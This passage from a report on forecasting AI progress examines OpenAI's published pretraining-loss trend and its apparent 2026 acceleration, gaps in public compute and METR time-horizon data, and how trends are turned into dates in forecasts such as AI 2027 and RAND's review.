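The third measure is the loss of base models, which does not depend on benchmarks. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's base models and argued that all developers should report theirs. He calls it *log-perplexity*, another name for the same loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

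OpenAI measured 13 models on the same sample of its own unpublished code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

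*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under a standard scaling law, steady growth in computation should bring smaller and smaller falls, but the falls became larger. In the terms used for hardware trends, this is a change of drift.

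The earlier trend was not very smooth either. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, slightly more than METR's fitted line falls over the whole period before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart. The sevenfold figure therefore compares 2026 with an average that includes a long stall.

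The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this stall explains the acceleration. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its base models, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up and then used computing power it already had. The loss would have fallen quickly for a while, and would then go back to falling more slowly.

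The two explanations give very different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70. Here is how long it would take to fall from 0.76 to the middle of that range:

| Yearly fall in loss | Where the rate comes from | Time to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | METR's line before February 2026 | 3.2 years |
| 0.058 | Average from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, about four years | 1.2 years |
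| 0.156 | METR's line since February 2026 | 5 months |

If gw is right, the middle row is the most sensible guide, because it averages the stall and the recovery. If AI systems are now finding improvements themselves, even the last row could be too slow. Less than a year of data after the break is not enough to settle this. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether OpenAI used more computation or used it better.

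Some of the pattern may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the curve after GPT-4 would look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of text to test on.

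#### What loss leaves out

Loss has some of the advantages of a hardware measure. It changes smoothly, nobody has to write harder questions as models improve, and it lets developers forecast how strong a base model will be. Kaplan (2026) called it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's. But loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is.

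The main weakness of extrapolating from loss is that it leaves out everything after the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who followed only the loss would have seen almost no progress during some of the fastest improvement in reasoning and mathematics.

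In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates this gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35–75%. So about half of the best open-weight models' progress did not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

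The measure could also become less reliable if companies agree to limit it. Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their systems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that companies could game the limit by building very capable models that score badly on the test text. Loss would then no longer forecast ability as it has so far.

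A change of pace at one company, such as OpenAI, is also a poor basis for forecasting the whole industry, because companies can change pace at different times. According to Nostalgebraist, OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI trends did so about a year apart.

### Gaps in the public data

Forecasters outside these companies have to combine what the companies and testers publish. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build a forecast from this public data but concluded that the data could not support one without strong assumptions. He audited the data instead, collecting records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

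Forecasting ability from computing power requires data on both for the same systems. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had a computation estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon but only eight had a computation estimate, and none of those eight was released in 2026. The gaps result from what companies choose to disclose, so forecasters cannot treat them as random.

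Costa also checked whether results from the two versions of METR's task set are comparable, using the seven systems that had horizons on both. If the new version had changed every task's difficulty by the same factor, each doubling on the old scale would equal one doubling on the new. He found that it equalled about 1.2, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. Anyone who joins the two series without an adjustment will mistake some of the change in the test for faster progress.

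Whether gains on MMLU matched gains on MMLU-Pro depended on the units. Across six systems, a gain of one unit of log-odds on MMLU corresponded to 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro, while a gain of one percentage point corresponded to 1.31 points. Log-odds are the more natural choice for scores with a maximum, though Costa cautions that the tests differ in content as well as difficulty. With only six systems in common, a moderate mismatch could easily go unnoticed, and detecting one of 10% would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

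METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's collection. Those 52 results share tasks, methods and possibly errors, so they provide much less evidence than 52 independent measurements would. METR's share partly reflects Costa's choices, because he selected systems for the analysis he had planned and does not claim to cover the whole field. The shortage of systems with both figures is harder to explain by his selection, since he was looking for those systems.

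Transistor counts also have gaps and changing definitions, as the many versions of Moore's law show, but researchers can still measure a chip's dimensions under a microscope years later. By contrast, METR could re-evaluate only 14 of 33 AI models on its new tasks, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older models.

### From a trend to a date

Even a perfect trend would give only the date of a certain horizon, score or loss. To forecast an event such as the automation of programming, one must also decide what level is enough. The next table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and shows how many years it would take to reach three possible requirements, at each of METR's doubling times on the expanded task set:

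| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The dates differ by less than five years, although the requirements differ by a factor of 120. As with the biological anchors, steep growth means that an error in the requirement shifts the date less. But a high success rate on well-defined tasks may never be enough by itself, however long the tasks are.

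The best-known forecast built partly on this trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027. One of its supporting forecasts extended the trend in METR's time horizon and gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last.

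When the scenario's forecasters graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, events the scenario places two years in would happen just over three years in. Progress over the same period was faster than METR's seven-month trend predicted, so it fell between the simple extrapolation and the accelerating one. The grading is useful because few forecasts of this kind make enough checkable claims to be scored. However, it covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI was supposed to have much effect on its own development.

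The same group's AI Futures Model, from December 2025, replaces the single curve with a simulation. It links effective compute to the time horizon, assumes a horizon at which AI can automate coding, and calculates how much that automation speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Shortages of computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slow that discovery. A METR researcher published a simplified version of the model in February 2026.

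This removes one weakness of trend extrapolation, because the drift can change for a stated reason. A user who expects spending to slow can enter that and see how the forecast dates change. But the model requires numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how much faster research goes when coding takes no effort. Past data can test the horizon trend at the start of the simulation, but the later stages depend on conditions that have not occurred before.

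In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the American research organisation RAND reviewed the whole range of forecasting methods. It found that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes and has done little independent testing of its most influential models. RAND considers trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws informative, but recommends that outsiders with no stake in the results look for ways the models that use these trends could fail.

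RAND also considers the signal stronger because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. But the three are less independent than this suggests, because people who answer surveys and trade in markets can see the same METR and Epoch AI charts that go into the models. A flaw in those charts could shift all three in the same direction.

Because precise dates are so uncertain, RAND advises governments to prepare for several scenarios and to agree in advance on *triggers*, observable events that would make them reconsider. Governments then don't have to pick a date, but someone still has to notice when a trigger occurs. One of RAND's examples is an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. In March 2026, the longest task in METR's set took less than 30 hours, which is too short to test for this.

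Outsiders can hardly observe whether AI is automating more than half of AI research. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.
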